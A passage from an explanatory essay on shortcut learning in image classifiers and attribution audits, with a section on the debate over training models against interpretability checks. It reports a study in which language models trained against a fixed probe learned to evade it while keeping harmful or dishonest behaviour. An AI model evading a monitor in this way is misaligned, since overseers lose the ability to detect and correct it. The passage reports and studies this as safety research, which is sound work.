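Achara and colleagues also tried weakening the suspicious regions inside the trained network. On the portraits, the ResNet-50's accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 20.8 to 74.8 per cent. On the X-rays, it rose only from 25.9 to 30.3 per cent, and InceptionV3's fell slightly. They suggest that the relevant signs vary too much in position on the X-rays. They tuned the strength of the correction on three quarters of the test images and measured the results on the rest, so the method used labelled examples from the balanced conditions, which a developer may not have.

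OSCAR's regions are at least eight pixels wide, so a region will often contain both an edge and its flanks, and moving the attribution two pixels sideways may not change the region's average at all. But in that case the audit also can't distinguish the duck's outline from the feathers beside it. The audit also needs roughly aligned images. A seam that appears in a different place in each photograph would largely disappear in the medians, as would most ducks, because their positions vary too. Since OSCAR computes everything from attribution maps, its results can justify a test with altered images, but that test would still have to confirm the shortcut.

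### Training on the measure that serves as the check

A developer who penalises the attribution map and then inspects it for shortcuts is using the same map for both training and evaluation. People who work on language model safety have argued since 2025 about whether this is ever wise.

Zvi (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, takes the strictest position, that developers may train on a system's final output but never on the method that produced it or on the technique they use to study that method. They need the technique to detect misbehaviour, and training on it would teach the model to defeat it. Benson (2026), in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, applies this warning to Goodfire, a company that had written about using interpretability in training, and argues that training on the technique eventually degrades it.

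On the other side, *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that the approach could plausibly be very helpful for safety, and that it would be a mistake not to research whether it is. The post leaves open whether using it in the most advanced models would do more good than harm. One comment in the discussion points out that reward models, long used to train language models, are nearly the same thing as a probe (a small classifier that reads a property from a network's internal activations) on the last layer, and that nothing very bad seems to have happened to interpretability as a result. The argument continued in July 2026 with a post titled *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden*, which *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* lists among the later posts.

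In September 2026, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* added experimental evidence to the dispute. The researchers trained language models to avoid internal activations that a probe associated with harmful or dishonest answers. Models trained against a fixed probe learned to evade it and kept the unwanted behaviour. Refitting the probe after every training step made harmful answers much rarer and improved honesty, with little loss of general ability. Afterwards, a newly trained probe could still detect the property about as well as in the original model. The researchers take this as evidence against a blanket ban on such training.

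Both results have a counterpart in image classifiers. A fixed edge map is like the fixed probe, because the network can satisfy the penalty by using pixels just outside the marked band to detect the edge. The equivalent of refitting the probe would be to find, during training, which pixels the network now uses to detect the edge and extend the penalty to them. Nobody appears to have tried this for edges, and around a thin crack it could do more harm than good. The finding that the property stays detectable also offers limited reassurance, because a feature can be easy to read from a network that doesn't use it, as gender was in the balanced portrait network.

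The objection to training on a check is strongest when developers have no other way to test the model. Developers of a language model may be unable to produce the situation they fear, so they depend on inspecting the model's internals. But the developer of a bird or wall classifier can often change the background or remove the seam in a photograph and count the errors. If these altered photographs are kept out of training, the developer can use the attribution map in the loss, as long as nobody then treats low attribution on edges as proof that the classifier doesn't rely on them.
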